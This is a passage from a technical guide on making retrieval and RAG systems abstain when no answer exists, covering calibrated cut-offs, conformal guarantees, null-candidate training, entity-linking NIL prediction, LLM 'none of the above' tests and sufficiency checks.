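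They then gave the top five documents for each BRIGHT query to an answering model, which was right 63.5% of the time. Here is its accuracy when it answered only the queries with the highest confidence.

| Share of queries answered | Chosen by top score | Chosen by gap to 25th score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64.5% | 68.8% |
| 25% | 65.6% | 71.0% |
| 10% | 65.8% | 74.1% |

The gap is clearly better, but no setting in the table reaches 80% accuracy. With the help-page time losses, abstaining on every query would waste less time than answering at any of these settings.

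A trained score can combine many such signals. Bacellar (2026), in *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval*, used logistic regression on nine features to predict whether a search had found all the passages a question needed. Answering only the half of the MuSiQue questions with the highest scores cut the failure rate from 39.5% to 20.6%. The method also transferred almost perfectly to a second dataset, but there question length alone predicted success just as well. Question length, like the video-search predictor that read only the query text, can't show whether a relevant answer exists.

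Veselý tested whether a search system for Czech nuclear regulations could detect questions that the regulations don't answer. GPT-4o wrote 1,010 questions that the regulations answer and 500 on topics they don't cover. The score of the top-ranked result separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.489, which is no better than guessing. A trained score that used 24 features reached 0.949. A cut-off on the trained score that accepted 90% of ordinary answerable questions also accepted 12% of the questions on absent topics.

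This is the most encouraging result for using scores to detect missing answers, but part of it may come from how the questions are worded. The features include statistics on each question's wording, and a language model may write differently when told to ask about something missing. In a separate test on eight document collections, Veselý also found that the score's average AUROC for predicting search failure fell from 0.856 after training on the same collection to 0.706 after training only on the other seven.

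### Cut-offs with a guarantee

A cut-off that meets its target on the tuning data often misses it on new queries. Bacellar measured this by splitting 1,000 MuSiQue questions in half 2,000 times. Each time, Bacellar used the simple rule of picking the lowest cut-off that met a target error rate on one half, then checked that cut-off on the other half. It missed the target in 56% to 67% of splits, because searching for the lowest cut-off favours one that met the target partly by luck.

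Conformal prediction avoids this by counting ranks in a calibration set, and it works for any shape of score distribution. Suppose the firm wants the search to return something for at most 5% of unanswerable queries, and it has 300 such queries that it didn't use for training.

1. Run each query and record its confidence score.
2. Sort the n = 300 scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate the rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Here it is ⌈301 × 0.95⌉, or 286.
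4. Use the 286th score as the cut-off, and return a result only if its confidence is higher.

This works because a new unanswerable query from the same source as the 300 is equally likely to take any of the 301 places in the sorted list. It exceeds the cut-off in 15 of those places, so the chance of a false answer is 15/301, or just under 5%. By the same arithmetic, the calibration set needs at least 19 queries for a 5% limit and 999 for a 0.1% limit.

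The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. With 300 queries, the true false-answer rate of a particular cut-off will usually be between about 3% and 8%. The method also doesn't limit needless abstentions. If the score doesn't separate good results from bad ones well, the cut-off will be so high that the system rejects most good results too.

Conformal methods can instead limit how often the cut-off excludes the correct page. Veselý calibrated on the scores of the correct pages and kept every page above the resulting cut-off. With a 90% target, the returned set included the correct page for 90% of queries on average. But the median set contained 27 pages, and a 95% target raised that to 106. Veselý had to leave out the 500 questions on absent topics because they have no correct page to calibrate on. A cut-off low enough to keep 27 pages for a typical answerable query would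 probably keep some for an unanswerable one too.

Someone who sees only the returned results may care most about the share that are wrong. Bacellar controlled this share using a method called Selection with Guaranteed Risk, which accepts a cut-off only if a statistical upper limit on the error rate meets the target. For example, if 45 of 250 returned results are wrong, the observed rate is 18%, but the upper limit is about 24% with the strictness Bacellar used, so the cut-off would fail a 20% target. The table compares this method with the simple rule, using about 500 labelled queries for each choice and a 10% permitted chance of missing the target.

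| Target error rate | Simple rule misses target | Simple rule's coverage | Guaranteed method misses target | Guaranteed method's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56% | 80% | 6% | 64% |
| 25% | 61% | 68% | 7% | 42% |
| 20% | 64% | 51% | 7% | 9% |
| 15% | 67% | 35% | 4% | 1% |

The method with a guarantee met it but answered fewer queries. At a 20% target, it found no acceptable cut-off in 60% of the splits, so it abstained on every query in those splits. The underlying search failed on about 41% of queries before any cut-off was applied, so a better retriever or a more informative score would make strict targets easier to certify. More labelled queries would also help by bringing the upper limit closer to the observed rate.

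All these guarantees assume that calibration queries and live queries come from the same distribution, or are at least exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical properties. Calibration queries may not meet this condition if test writers invented them, or if they come from last year's logs and employees now ask about other things.

A guarantee can also hold overall while failing for one group of queries. If a tenth of the firm's unanswerable queries are about parking, the system could give false answers to 32% of those and 2% of the rest, and its overall rate would still be 5%. Calibrating each group separately solves this, as Veselý did for two types of question, but every group then needs enough labelled queries.

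### How the number of candidates matters

A larger collection gives an unanswerable query more chances to match something by accident. If each candidate has a chance r of scoring above the cut-off wrongly, and the N candidates are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − r)^N

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives this formula for searching a collection of faces, along with the approximation N × r for small rates. Even a false-match rate of 0.1% per candidate produces a false match for 63% of unanswerable queries when there are 1,000 candidates.

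| Candidates | Unanswerable queries with a false match, if r is 0.1% | r needed to keep this at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0005% |

The 50-candidate row doesn't necessarily apply to a reranker that scores 50 pages. The retriever chose those pages from the whole collection because they resemble the query, so each is far more likely to cause a false match than a random page. A developer should therefore calibrate the cut-off on complete searches of the real collection, not on random pairs of queries and pages.

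Real candidates are also not independent. If ten nearly identical pages all match or all fail together, they create about as many chances for error as one page. The formula then overstates the chance of error, but N × r is still an upper limit if r is the average rate over the candidates.

The chance of a false match can depend more on which pages a collection contains than on how many. Suppose that for the query "Zanzibar parking", each of the 200 pages about parking elsewhere has a 1% chance of a false match, and each of the other 9,800 pages has a 0.0001% chance. If the chances are independent, the parking pages have an 87% chance of producing at least one false match, and all the others together have a 1% chance. Adding 200 more parking pages would raise the 87% to 98%. NIST describes the same effect in face recognition, where false matches depend on how many people in the collection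 share the searched person's age, sex and origin.

### How face recognition measures absence

Face identification has dealt with this problem for years, because police and border agencies often search for people who are not in their databases. NIST tests algorithms on these searches and on searches for people who are enrolled. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for absent people that return someone above the cut-off, so it corresponds to the false-answer rate. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to return the right person above the cut-off. This rate counts both needless abstentions and ranking errors.

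NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) distinguishes two ways of using the same algorithm. In investigation, the cut-off is zero and a person examines the list of candidates, as a user would with ordinary search results. In identification, the cut-off is above zero, so the system may return no one. Both error rates depend on the number of people enrolled, which NIST states with the results.

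In an older NIST evaluation with 1.6 million people enrolled, a stricter cut-off made the best algorithm miss more correct matches. It found the right person 89% of the time when it produced a false candidate in one of every two searches on average, and 85% when false candidates were limited to one in ten searches. By the approximation above, the stricter setting allows one false match in about 16 million comparisons. The largest of the current NIST tests uses a database of 12 million identities, according to the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026).

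The trade-off is probably less favourable in document search. Photographs of two strangers usually differ in many ways, but a page on parking in Lisbon may differ from the page an employee needs in little more than the name of the city.

As the database grows, some face recognition algorithms keep the false positive rate steady by adjusting for the highest scores among people who don't match. The formula doesn't apply to these algorithms, so NIST recommends measuring their behaviour in full searches. In its iris recognition tests, NIST also reports how database size affects accuracy.

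The firm can do the same with its help pages by running its unanswerable queries against a random quarter of the collection, then half, then all of it, with the same cut-off each time. If the false-answer rate climbs from 1.3% to 2.5% to 5%, it is growing roughly in proportion to the number of pages, and doubling the collection again would bring it to nearly 10%. If the rate barely changes, the score already adjusts for collection size.

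### When to recalibrate

Growth is the most predictable reason to reset a cut-off. If the formula above holds, a 5% false-answer rate will rise to 40% when the collection grows tenfold with a similar mix of pages. New pages can also answer test queries that previously had no answer, so someone has to recheck the labels before reusing the old test queries. Otherwise, correct results will count as false answers and push the new cut-off too high.

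A new embedding model or reranker requires a new cut-off, because its scores may be on a different scale. In an example from slides by Grother of NIST, one algorithm gave a score of 6803.72 to a pair of John Lennon photographs taken about five years apart, and another gave the same pair 0.4118. Both scores indicated a strong match. The problem can be easy to miss when the old and new embedding models both use cosine similarity, because a cut-off of 0.8 looks valid for either. Splitting pages differently or changing the length of the short list can also shift the scores.

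Changes in what people ask are harder to notice. Sometimes only the proportion of unanswerable queries changes. Suppose the top result was right for half the calibration queries but is right for only a fifth of live ones. If right and wrong results each have the same distribution of scores as before, the true odds of being right are a quarter of those the calibration curve gives. A stated 80% chance (odds of 4 to 1) is then a true chance of 50%. To keep the true chance above 80%, the firm would have to raise its cut-off to a stated 94%. A conformal limit on false answers to unanswerable queries would still hold, because it doesn't depend on how common those queries are.

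If employees start asking about new subjects, no such correction is available, and the firm needs new labels. The easiest warning sign to track is a change in the share of queries on which the system abstains, because measuring it requires no labels. But errors can grow while that share stays constant, so someone should also regularly check a random sample of live queries, including some that returned nothing.

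Resetting the cut-off is often enough after a change, and it requires only new scores and labels. But if the confidence score no longer separates right results from wrong ones, as happened when Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues applied the SciDocs regression to other datasets, resetting the cut-off won't restore the score's accuracy. The developer then has to refit the score on recent queries and set aside other recent queries to choose the new cut-off.

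## Training the ranker with "none of these" as an option

A better cut-off cannot help when an irrelevant page for one query outscores the right page for another. A developer who can retrain the ranker can change the scores by adding "none of these" as a candidate during training.

### What a null candidate does to the loss

Let s₀ be the null's score. For a query with a relevant page, the softmax loss becomes

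L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s₀/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)) ]

For an unanswerable query, the null is the right choice, so its score goes on top:

L = −log [ exp(s₀/τ) / (exp(s₀/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)) ]

The simplest design fixes s₀ at zero. The table shows how the loss changes when three pages' scores rise or fall together, with τ = 1.

| Scores | Ordinary loss, first page relevant | With null, first page relevant | With null, no page relevant |
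|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 11, 10 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 12.4 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 2.5 |
| −8, −9, −10 | 0.41 | 8.0 | 0.0005 |

The ordinary loss is the same in every row. When the null is included, answerable queries raise the real candidates' scores and unanswerable ones lower them, so training needs both kinds. If every training query has an answer, the loss keeps falling as these scores rise, and the null never gets the highest score.

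Suppose the retrained ranker gives the three best pages for "Zanzibar parking" scores of −1, −2 and −2. The null's share of the softmax is then 61%, and the system returns nothing. For "reset password", scores of 3, 0 and 0 give the password page a share of 87%, which is above an 80% cut-off, so the same rule now handles both queries.

The null's score can also depend on the query. For example, the developer can train a vector for an imaginary null page and compare it with each query's vector. Then, as with BERT's null score, a shift that changes the scores of the null and the real pages equally doesn't affect their ranking.

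A loss can also fix the level without a null. Sheikholeslami, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing What Matters*, compare a relevant passage for one query with an irrelevant passage for another:

L = −log σ( s(q₁, relevant passage) − s(q₂, irrelevant passage) )

If all of one query's scores are too high, its irrelevant passages outscore other queries' relevant ones and the loss rises. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, training with this loss raised a small model's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.84, measured over passages pooled from all queries. The model's nDCG@10 fell from 0.46 to 0.43, although a larger model's rose slightly. The developer still has to choose a cut-off, because adding the same constant to every query's scores doesn't change the loss.

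### A learned threshold when several candidates can qualify

In a softmax, two good pages compete with each other as well as with the null. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Document-Level Relation Extraction with Adaptive Thresholding and Localized Context Pooling*, don't require the system to pick a single answer. Their task is to find which relations a document states between two entities. For the politician John Stanistreet and the city of Bendigo, the answer is both place of birth and place of death. Most systems must also handle pairs with no relation.

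Their model, ATLOP, has an extra threshold class whose score t depends on the pair. The loss has two parts, where P is the set of correct relations and N the set of incorrect ones:

L₁ = −Σ_{r in P} log [ exp(s_r) / (exp(t) + Σ_{r′ in P} exp(s_r′)) ]

L₂ = −log [ exp(t) / (exp(t) + Σ_{r′ in N} exp(s_r′)) ]

Training pushes the scores of correct relations above the threshold and the scores of incorrect ones below it. When no relation holds, all of them are incorrect, so training pushes them all below the threshold. The system returns every relation that scores above the threshold, which may be none.

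Zhou and colleagues compared this with two kinds of tuned cut-off on DocRED, a set of Wikipedia documents.

| Method | F1 on tuning data | F1 on test data |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for all relations | 60.14 | 60.62 |
| A separate cut-off for each relation | 61.73 | 60.35 |
| Learned threshold | 61.27 | 61.30 |

The separate cut-offs did best on the data used to tune them and worst on the test data. The learned threshold generalised better, but it beat a single cut-off by only 0.7 points. It also has to be trained with its own loss function. Applying the threshold rule to a model trained with ordinary yes/no labels lowered F1 on the tuning data to 41.74.

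*GLiDRE* (2025) reports no gain from adapting the idea to a different relation-extraction model. Its best single cut-off was consistently close to 0.5, and tuning a separate cut-off for each relation did not help on the test set either. The change to computing the threshold with a separate small network may explain the failure, or the model's scores may already have been comparable enough for one cut-off.

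### A cut-off predicted for each query

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *pEBR*, wanted a shopping search to return many products for "phone" and few for "Huawei mate 50 pro". Their model predicts a temperature τ_q for each query, and they assume that the relevant products' cosine similarities follow a distribution set by that temperature. In the version they tested, each similarity s becomes z = (1 + s)/2, and the loss is

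L = −log [ z⁺^(1/τ_q) / Σⱼ zⱼ^(1/τ_q) ]

The cut-off is the similarity below which the assumed distribution puts a chosen fraction p of relevant products:

cut-off = 2 · p^τ_q − 1

When p is 0.5, the cut-off is 0.87 for a narrow query with a temperature of 0.1 and 0.41 for a broad query with a temperature of 0.5.

They compared three rules on data from the retailer JD.com, adjusting each to return about 1,500 products per query on average. Returning a fixed number of products gave a precision of 0.33% and a recall of 93.3%. A fixed similarity cut-off gave 0.44% and 93.6%, and the predicted cut-off gave 0.58% and 94.1%. In a week-long live test, the share of users who bought something rose by a relative 0.19%.

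These results concern how many products to return when some are relevant. Multiplying all of a query's z values by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not fix their overall level as a null does. The cut-off therefore relies on the assumed distribution, and training does not teach the model to recognize unanswerable queries.

### NIL prediction in entity linking

Entity linking matches a name in a text to an entry in a knowledge base such as Wikipedia. When a name has no entry, the system should return NIL. *Neural Entity Linking* (2020), a survey, lists four common ways to do this. A system can return NIL when its first stage finds no candidates, when the best score is below a cut-off, when a special NIL entity ranks first, or when a separate classifier rejects the top-ranked candidate.

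*Reveal the Unknown* (2023) describes a method of the third kind, in which NIL replaces the last candidate on the short list so that the reranker always has a chance to choose it. The reranker reads a short text standing for NIL, and the wording of that text affects its performance. An optional second loss trains the model to judge from the name and its context alone whether an entry exists:

L = L_ranking + λ · L_NIL

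The constant λ sets the weight of this second judgment. A help-page search could use the same design, but a judgment made without looking at the candidates would not change when someone adds the missing page.

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Learn to Not Link*, trained models with a yes/no loss on each pair of name and entry, and returned NIL if no entry's score σ(s) reached 0.5. This amounts to adding a null with a raw score fixed at zero, because σ(s) = exp(s)/(exp(s) + exp(0)), which is a softmax over the candidate's raw score s and the null's. The model compares each candidate with the null separately, so several candidates or none may score higher than the null.

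Their dataset, NEL, has 9,924 names in context, and a third of them have no correct entry. They also tested on AIDA, an older set of news articles. The table gives the accuracy of two rerankers. The second also predicts types, such as "album" or "film", and checks that the name and the entry match.

| Test | Model | Accuracy when an entry exists | Accuracy when none exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEL | text only | 84.1% | 88.9% |
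| NEL | text and types | 87.0% | 89.2% |
| AIDA | text only | 83.1% | 45.2% |
| AIDA | text and types | 84.4% | 58.5% |

Types helped with near misses. One text mentions the film *Home Before Dark*, which had no Wikipedia entry, but an album of that name did. The reranker with types returned NIL, while the one without types linked the film to the album.

In the NEL test, 83% of the NIL cases are ordinary phrases that match a title, such as "the householder", which is also the name of a novel. In the AIDA test, most are real people or things without a Wikipedia entry, such as a journalist called Peter Blackburn, when Wikipedia has entries only for a bishop, a politician and a badminton player of that name. These cases are more like "Zanzibar parking", so AIDA's lower figures are probably the better guide for document search.

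### Language models as rerankers

Language models rerank in two main ways, which *RankLLM* (2025) calls pointwise and listwise. A pointwise reranker, such as the yes/no models described earlier, judges each page separately and can reject all of them.

A listwise reranker reads many candidates together and writes out their order. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) describes the typical output as a string of identifiers, such as "[2] > [3]". This format can't express that all the pages are bad. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) describes how some listwise models skip writing the full order and sort candidates by the scores the model gives their identifiers when it generates its first word. Those scores only determine the order within one list, so they have the same weakness as other relative scores.

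A developer could add "none of these pages answers the query" to the list being ranked and discard every page ranked below it. This is harder with long lists, because listwise rerankers usually process them in overlapping chunks. Each chunk would need its own "none" entry, and a "none" that ranks first in one chunk rules out only the pages in that chunk. A simpler approach is to order the pages with the listwise model and then use a pointwise model to check whether the first few answer the query.

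### What models do with "none of the above"

Multiple-choice tests give some idea of how well a language model would use a "none of these" option. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Average accuracy was 73.8% on the original questions. It fell to 35.0% when "None of the above" replaced the right option and so became the correct answer, but only to 67.4% when it replaced a wrong option. The models' main problem was therefore failing to choose "none" when it was correct.

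Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, made the same replacement with slightly different wording. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from harder mathematics questions. The models were told that a wrong choice would lose a point and that they should abstain if no option was valid.

| Experiment | Model | Correct when the right option is listed | Correct when it is missing |
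|---|---|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 91% | 66% |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 88% | 38% |
| Sánchez Salido and colleagues | o3-mini | 89% | 65% |
| | GPT-4o | 84% | 58% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| Kim and Jung | GPT-5 | 98% | 88% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 79% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 96% | 90% |
| | GPT-4.1-nano | 78% | 48% |

Newer models did better, but the subject of the questions probably accounts for some of the difference. In mathematics, a model can work out the answer first and then notice that it isn't listed. GPT-5-mini wrongly chose an option on 14% of the mathematics questions and on 47% of a smaller set of questions from many subjects. These tests don't cover the strongest current models, which may do better.

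Some of the failures could come from questions the model could not have answered anyway. Kim and Jung checked this by keeping only questions a model had answered correctly in all three runs with the right option present. On those questions, Claude Sonnet 5 still chose a wrong option 19% of the time, and GPT-5 10% of the time.

The wording of the instructions affected wrong choices more than the size of the penalty did. Gemini 3 Flash chose a wrong option for 31% of the questions it could reliably answer when the instructions mentioned only the penalty, and for 9% when they also said that there might be no valid option. Changing the penalty from half a point to two points made almost no difference. These rates cover only lists with no right option, so they don't show whether the same instruction would also cause needless abstentions.

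The option's wording and position also affect the result. In the tests by Tam and colleagues, GPT-4o mini was right 48% of the time when the option read "None of the above" and 38% when it read "Answer not found". In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) varied the option's position in questions about videos, and Qwen3-VL-8B correctly chose it 18% of the time when it was listed first and 30% when it was listed third. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a smaller average effect for an "unknown" option, which the model chose 92.6% of the time when it was listed first and about 95% elsewhere. But 7.8% of questions switched between an answer and an abstention when only the order changed. A developer who adds "none" to a list should therefore test it in several positions.

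When Wang and colleagues prompted Qwen3-VL-8B to compare each option with the video step by step before answering, it detected 48% of the lists without a right answer, up from 17%. However, its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 67% to 64%, and its average reply grew from 8 tokens to more than 1,000. Without a hint that the answer might be missing, it detected only 4% of these lists, even with step-by-step checking.

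### Which wrong pages to train on

A ranker learns when to choose "none of these" from the irrelevant pages in its training data, called negatives. For the query "Where can I park at the Zanzibar office?", it would learn quite different things from three kinds of negative.

| Page labelled irrelevant | What the ranker learns |
|---|---|
| Parental leave, picked at random | A page on another subject does not qualify |
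| Parking in Lisbon, a near miss | A page on the right subject can still lack the answer |
| "Leaving your car in Stone Town", which nobody checked | A page with the answer should lose to the null |

Random negatives are simple to collect, and according to *Learning Diverse Document Representations with Deep Query Interactions for Dense Retrieval* (2022), easy negatives teach a model to tell topics apart. They stop being useful once the model can do that. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey, warns that a model trained on negatives that are too easy may fail to separate relevant passages from difficult irrelevant ones. A null trained only against random pages would probably rank first when the collection has nothing on parking, but rank below an irrelevant page on parking in Lisbon.

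In the video questions, a missing answer was harder to recognise when the wrong options were near misses. On questions about the order and timing of events, the wrong options had an average similarity in meaning of 0.78 to the removed answer, compared with 0.66 on other questions. Most of the open models recognised a missing answer less often on the order and timing questions.

Near misses are also the most likely to be mislabeled, because a page that closely resembles an answer sometimes is one. Zhu and colleagues checked 300 mentions labeled NIL in AIDA and found that 50 should have been linked to an entry. One was "EU" in a headline about the EU rejecting a German call to boycott British lamb.

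Such labeling errors do more damage when the ranker has a "none" option than in ordinary ranking, because they teach the model to abstain when it has found the answer. Suppose 10% of the training queries that have a good page are labeled "none". The model then minimizes its loss by giving such pages a probability of 90%. If the system must be 95% confident to answer, it will decline all of these queries. Developers should therefore check near misses by hand or with a strong language model, especially those the current ranker scores highest. They can make unanswerable training queries as they would for a test set, by removing answer pages and searching again, as long as the two sets use different queries.

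### How many unanswerable queries to include

Zhu and colleagues varied the number of NIL examples in training. Without any, accuracy on NIL cases fell sharply, as one would expect from the loss. Adding a quarter of the ordinary-phrase examples, about 550, brought it back to a decent level. Adding more did little for rerankers that read the name and the entry together, but embedding models kept improving.

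More examples can also make a model too reluctant to answer. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on three versions of each question: the original, one where "none of the above" was right, and one where it was wrong, so "none" was right in half the training questions that offered it.

| Test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "None" is right | 28.5% | 57.7% |
| "None" is offered but wrong | 64.1% | 54.7% |
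| "None" is not offered | 63.2% | 63.6% |

Training raised accuracy by 29 points on questions where "none" was the right answer and lowered it by 9 points on the rest. The trained model therefore gets more questions right overall only if "none" is the right answer to more than about 24% of them. A firm whose employees rarely search for pages that don't exist would get fewer correct results than with the untrained model.

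Part of this trade-off comes from the training mix, and the odds correction described earlier can undo it. Suppose half the training queries are unanswerable, and the ranker gives the null a share of 60% and the best page 40%. If only 10% of live queries are unanswerable, the odds that an answer exists are nine times higher than in training. The page's odds rise from 4:6 to 36:6, a share of 86%, so the system should return it. Subtracting τ · ln 9 (2.2 when τ is 1) from the null's score makes the same correction for every query. A developer can therefore train the ranker on as many unanswerable queries as it needs and adjust the null's score afterwards, as long as answerable and unanswerable queries each look the same in training and in use.

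### When a tuned cut-off does as well

If training only moves all the scores up or down relative to the null, tuning a cut-off on the original ranker would have done the same. Retraining is worthwhile when it changes which queries score highest, for example by lowering the score of the Lisbon parking page without lowering the scores of real answers.

A reranker trained with yes/no labels already has an implicit null at zero, so it makes sense to tune its cut-off first. Tuning also needs less data than training a null. The regression of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues began to help after a few dozen labelled queries, while the entity-linking experiment used about 550 examples. Adding a null can help more with embedding models trained with an ordinary softmax.

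To compare the two approaches, the developer can set both systems to the same needless-abstention rate, such as 10%, and measure their false-answer rates on queries that neither has seen. The queries should include near misses, since a null trained on random negatives can score well on queries about subjects the collection doesn't cover. With 300 unanswerable queries, a drop in the false-answer rate from 20% to 18% is within the margin of error and would not justify retraining the ranker every time the collection changes.

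## Checking whether the retrieved passages are enough to answer

A ranker with a null option can reject every page on the wrong subject, but a page on the right subject may still lack the answer. *S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "In which country was the director of *Home Alone* born?" A search will probably find a passage that names the director, Chris Columbus. That passage is relevant, because the answer depends on who the director is, but it is not sufficient, because it doesn't give his country of birth.

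After retrieval, a sufficiency check tests whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. If they do, the answering model writes the reply. Otherwise, the system searches again or abstains.

### What counts as enough

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines passages as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in them. An answer is plausible if it could be an answer to the question, so the answer to a question about a birthplace must be a location. Several later papers build on this definition.

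The definition doesn't mention the correct answer, so a system can apply it to live queries. This also means that passages can be sufficient but wrong. An outdated help page that gives last year's parking fee is sufficient for a question about the fee, so a sufficiency check won't detect the error.

Joren and colleagues allow a reader to combine facts but not to assume connections. Knowing that Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't establish where Bob was born, but knowing that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York does. Similarly, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the text also mentions a train trip from Paris to Marseille, the reader can conclude that the country is France.

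How much inference a check should allow is partly a choice. *Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) describes a test question about who owns the rail lines in Victoria. The passage lists the companies that run trains there, but the test's builders had removed the statement that the government owns the lines. A lenient check inferred that the operators own them and accepted the passage. When Jain and Garimella instructed the check to reject inferences, its accuracy on that test rose from 58% to 90%. But every passage in the test lacked the answer, so being stricter could only help. On a firm's own queries, a strict check would also sometimes abstain when the passage was enough to answer.

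### Asking a language model

The simplest check is to ask a language model whether the passages are sufficient. Joren and colleagues prompt the model to list the smaller questions it must settle, answer each one, and give a verdict of 1 or 0. They tested this and other methods on 115 difficult examples that people had labelled.

| Method | Needs the correct answer? | Accuracy | Share of sufficient cases recognised |
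|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example | no | 93% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | no | 87% | 87% |
| FLAMe, a smaller rating model | no | 88% | 94% |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | yes | 83% | 73% |
| Search for the answer's exact text | yes | 81% | 76% |

The 93% comes from only 115 examples, so its margin of error is about five points either way, and later tests of the same prompt gave lower figures. Jain and Garimella used the prompt with GPT-4o and got 88% on one set of questions that take two to four steps, but only 59% on the hardest version of MuSiQue, where guessing would give 50%. In the tests by Chen and colleagues described earlier, GPT-6 Luna's pairwise accuracy averaged 0.784 across six datasets, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.540, barely better than guessing.

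Models can also be too lenient. In *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of video questions, Gemini 3 Flash judged 46% to 81% of clips sufficient, depending on the test, even though the clips ended before the evidence appeared. Verdicts can also change between runs. According to a passage that Jain and Garimella used, Metallica's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to their tour. When asked whether the passage shows how much the band earned from the tour, the same model answered yes in one run and no in another.

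Jain and Garimella's remedy is to ask a small model what information is missing instead of whether the passages are sufficient. The model answers five times, and the system keeps the answer most similar in meaning to the others. GPT-4o then looks for that information in the passages, which count as sufficient if they contain it. This raised accuracy from 59% to 72% on the hardest MuSiQue set, and from 64% to 79% on questions about BBC news articles. The method requires six model calls per question, but it also produces a description of the missing information, which the system can show to the user or turn into another search.

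### Checking a draft answer

An entailment model classifies whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither, so the system must first draft an answer to test. If the passages support the draft, they are sufficient. Passages that don't support it may still contain a good answer that the draft missed. This partly explains why TRUE-NLI identified only 73% of the sufficient cases, although it was usually right when it labelled a case sufficient.

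Checking only that the draft is consistent with the passages is a weaker test. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) points out that this doesn't show whether the passages contain the answer. The draft answer "Staff need a permit" is consistent with a page on parking permits, but it doesn't tell an employee where to get one.

Most entailment checks score each passage separately and then combine the scores. The obvious ways of combining them fail when an answer depends on several passages. Suppose the draft answer to the *Home Alone* question is "the United States". A passage that calls *Home Alone* an American film may look supportive, so taking the highest score would approve the draft even though no passage mentions the director's birth. Averaging the scores instead could let nine neutral passages outweigh one that contradicts the draft.

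In *SURE-RAG*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) instead trained a small classifier on several features of the passage scores, including the strongest support, the strongest contradiction and how much the passages disagree. They tested it on altered HotpotQA questions, where the verdict could be supported, refuted or insufficient. The classifier's F1, averaged over the three verdicts, was 0.90, compared with 0.65 for averaging the passage scores, 0.59 for taking the highest and 0.61 for word overlap alone. A model that read all the passages at once scored 0.89, so the main benefit seems to come from considering the passages together.

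That result didn't carry over to HaluBench, a test of more natural errors in model answers. SURE-RAG scored 0.33 there at detecting unsafe answers, while GPT-4o scored 0.74, even though GPT-4o had done worse than SURE-RAG on the altered questions (0.73). A check trained on artificially removed evidence therefore needs testing on the errors a live system makes.

### Splitting the question into parts

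Another approach is to split the question and check each part. The *Home Alone* question becomes "Who directed *Home Alone*?" and "In which country was Chris Columbus born?" Each of these can be answered from a single passage.

*Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) measures how much this helps an entailment model find the passage that supports a later step, using 500 MuSiQue questions.

| What the model checks each passage against | Score |
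|---|---|
| The original question | 0.546 |
| Sub-questions written from the original question alone | 0.533 |
| The dataset's own sub-question, with earlier answers filled in | 0.840 |
| The same sub-question and its correct answer | 0.936 |

Splitting the question in advance didn't help, because nobody can write "In which country was Chris Columbus born?" without knowing who directed the film. The model that writes the sub-questions has to read retrieved text first. When it did, the score rose to 0.661 on questions where the top passage was correct, but stayed at 0.546 on the others, the same as with no splitting.

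S2G-RAG therefore alternates between searching and checking. After each search, a small trained model decides whether the collected sentences are sufficient and, if they aren't, lists what is missing. For the *Home Alone* question, it might list "Chris Columbus" as the target and "country of birth" as the missing attribute. The system adds these words to the question and searches again, up to four times. S2G-RAG gave exactly the right answer to 43% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 33% for an earlier method that judges draft answers and used the same keyword search and answering model. On TriviaQA, where one article is often enough, the score rose only from 71% to 72%.

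These gains come from finding more evidence. After the last search, S2G-RAG writes an answer even if the check finds a gap, so a developer who wants abstention has to change that step. Google has also built a sufficiency check into a commercial product that searches repeatedly. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* reports accuracy up to 34% higher than standard RAG, but that figure covers the whole system, including its planning and extra searches.

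### RINSE, a check that combines three signals

Calling a large model for every query is slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues designed RINSE to judge sufficiency with small models that run locally and never write an answer. RINSE combines three scores, which they call readers.

- **Coverage** checks whether the passages address every part of the question. It cuts the question into short overlapping pieces and finds the best match for each one, using shared words and a small reranker.
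- **Answer span** looks for any candidate answer. A small reading model finds the best-scoring stretch of text in each passage and subtracts its score for "no answer", as BERT does. The highest difference over all passages is the reader's score.
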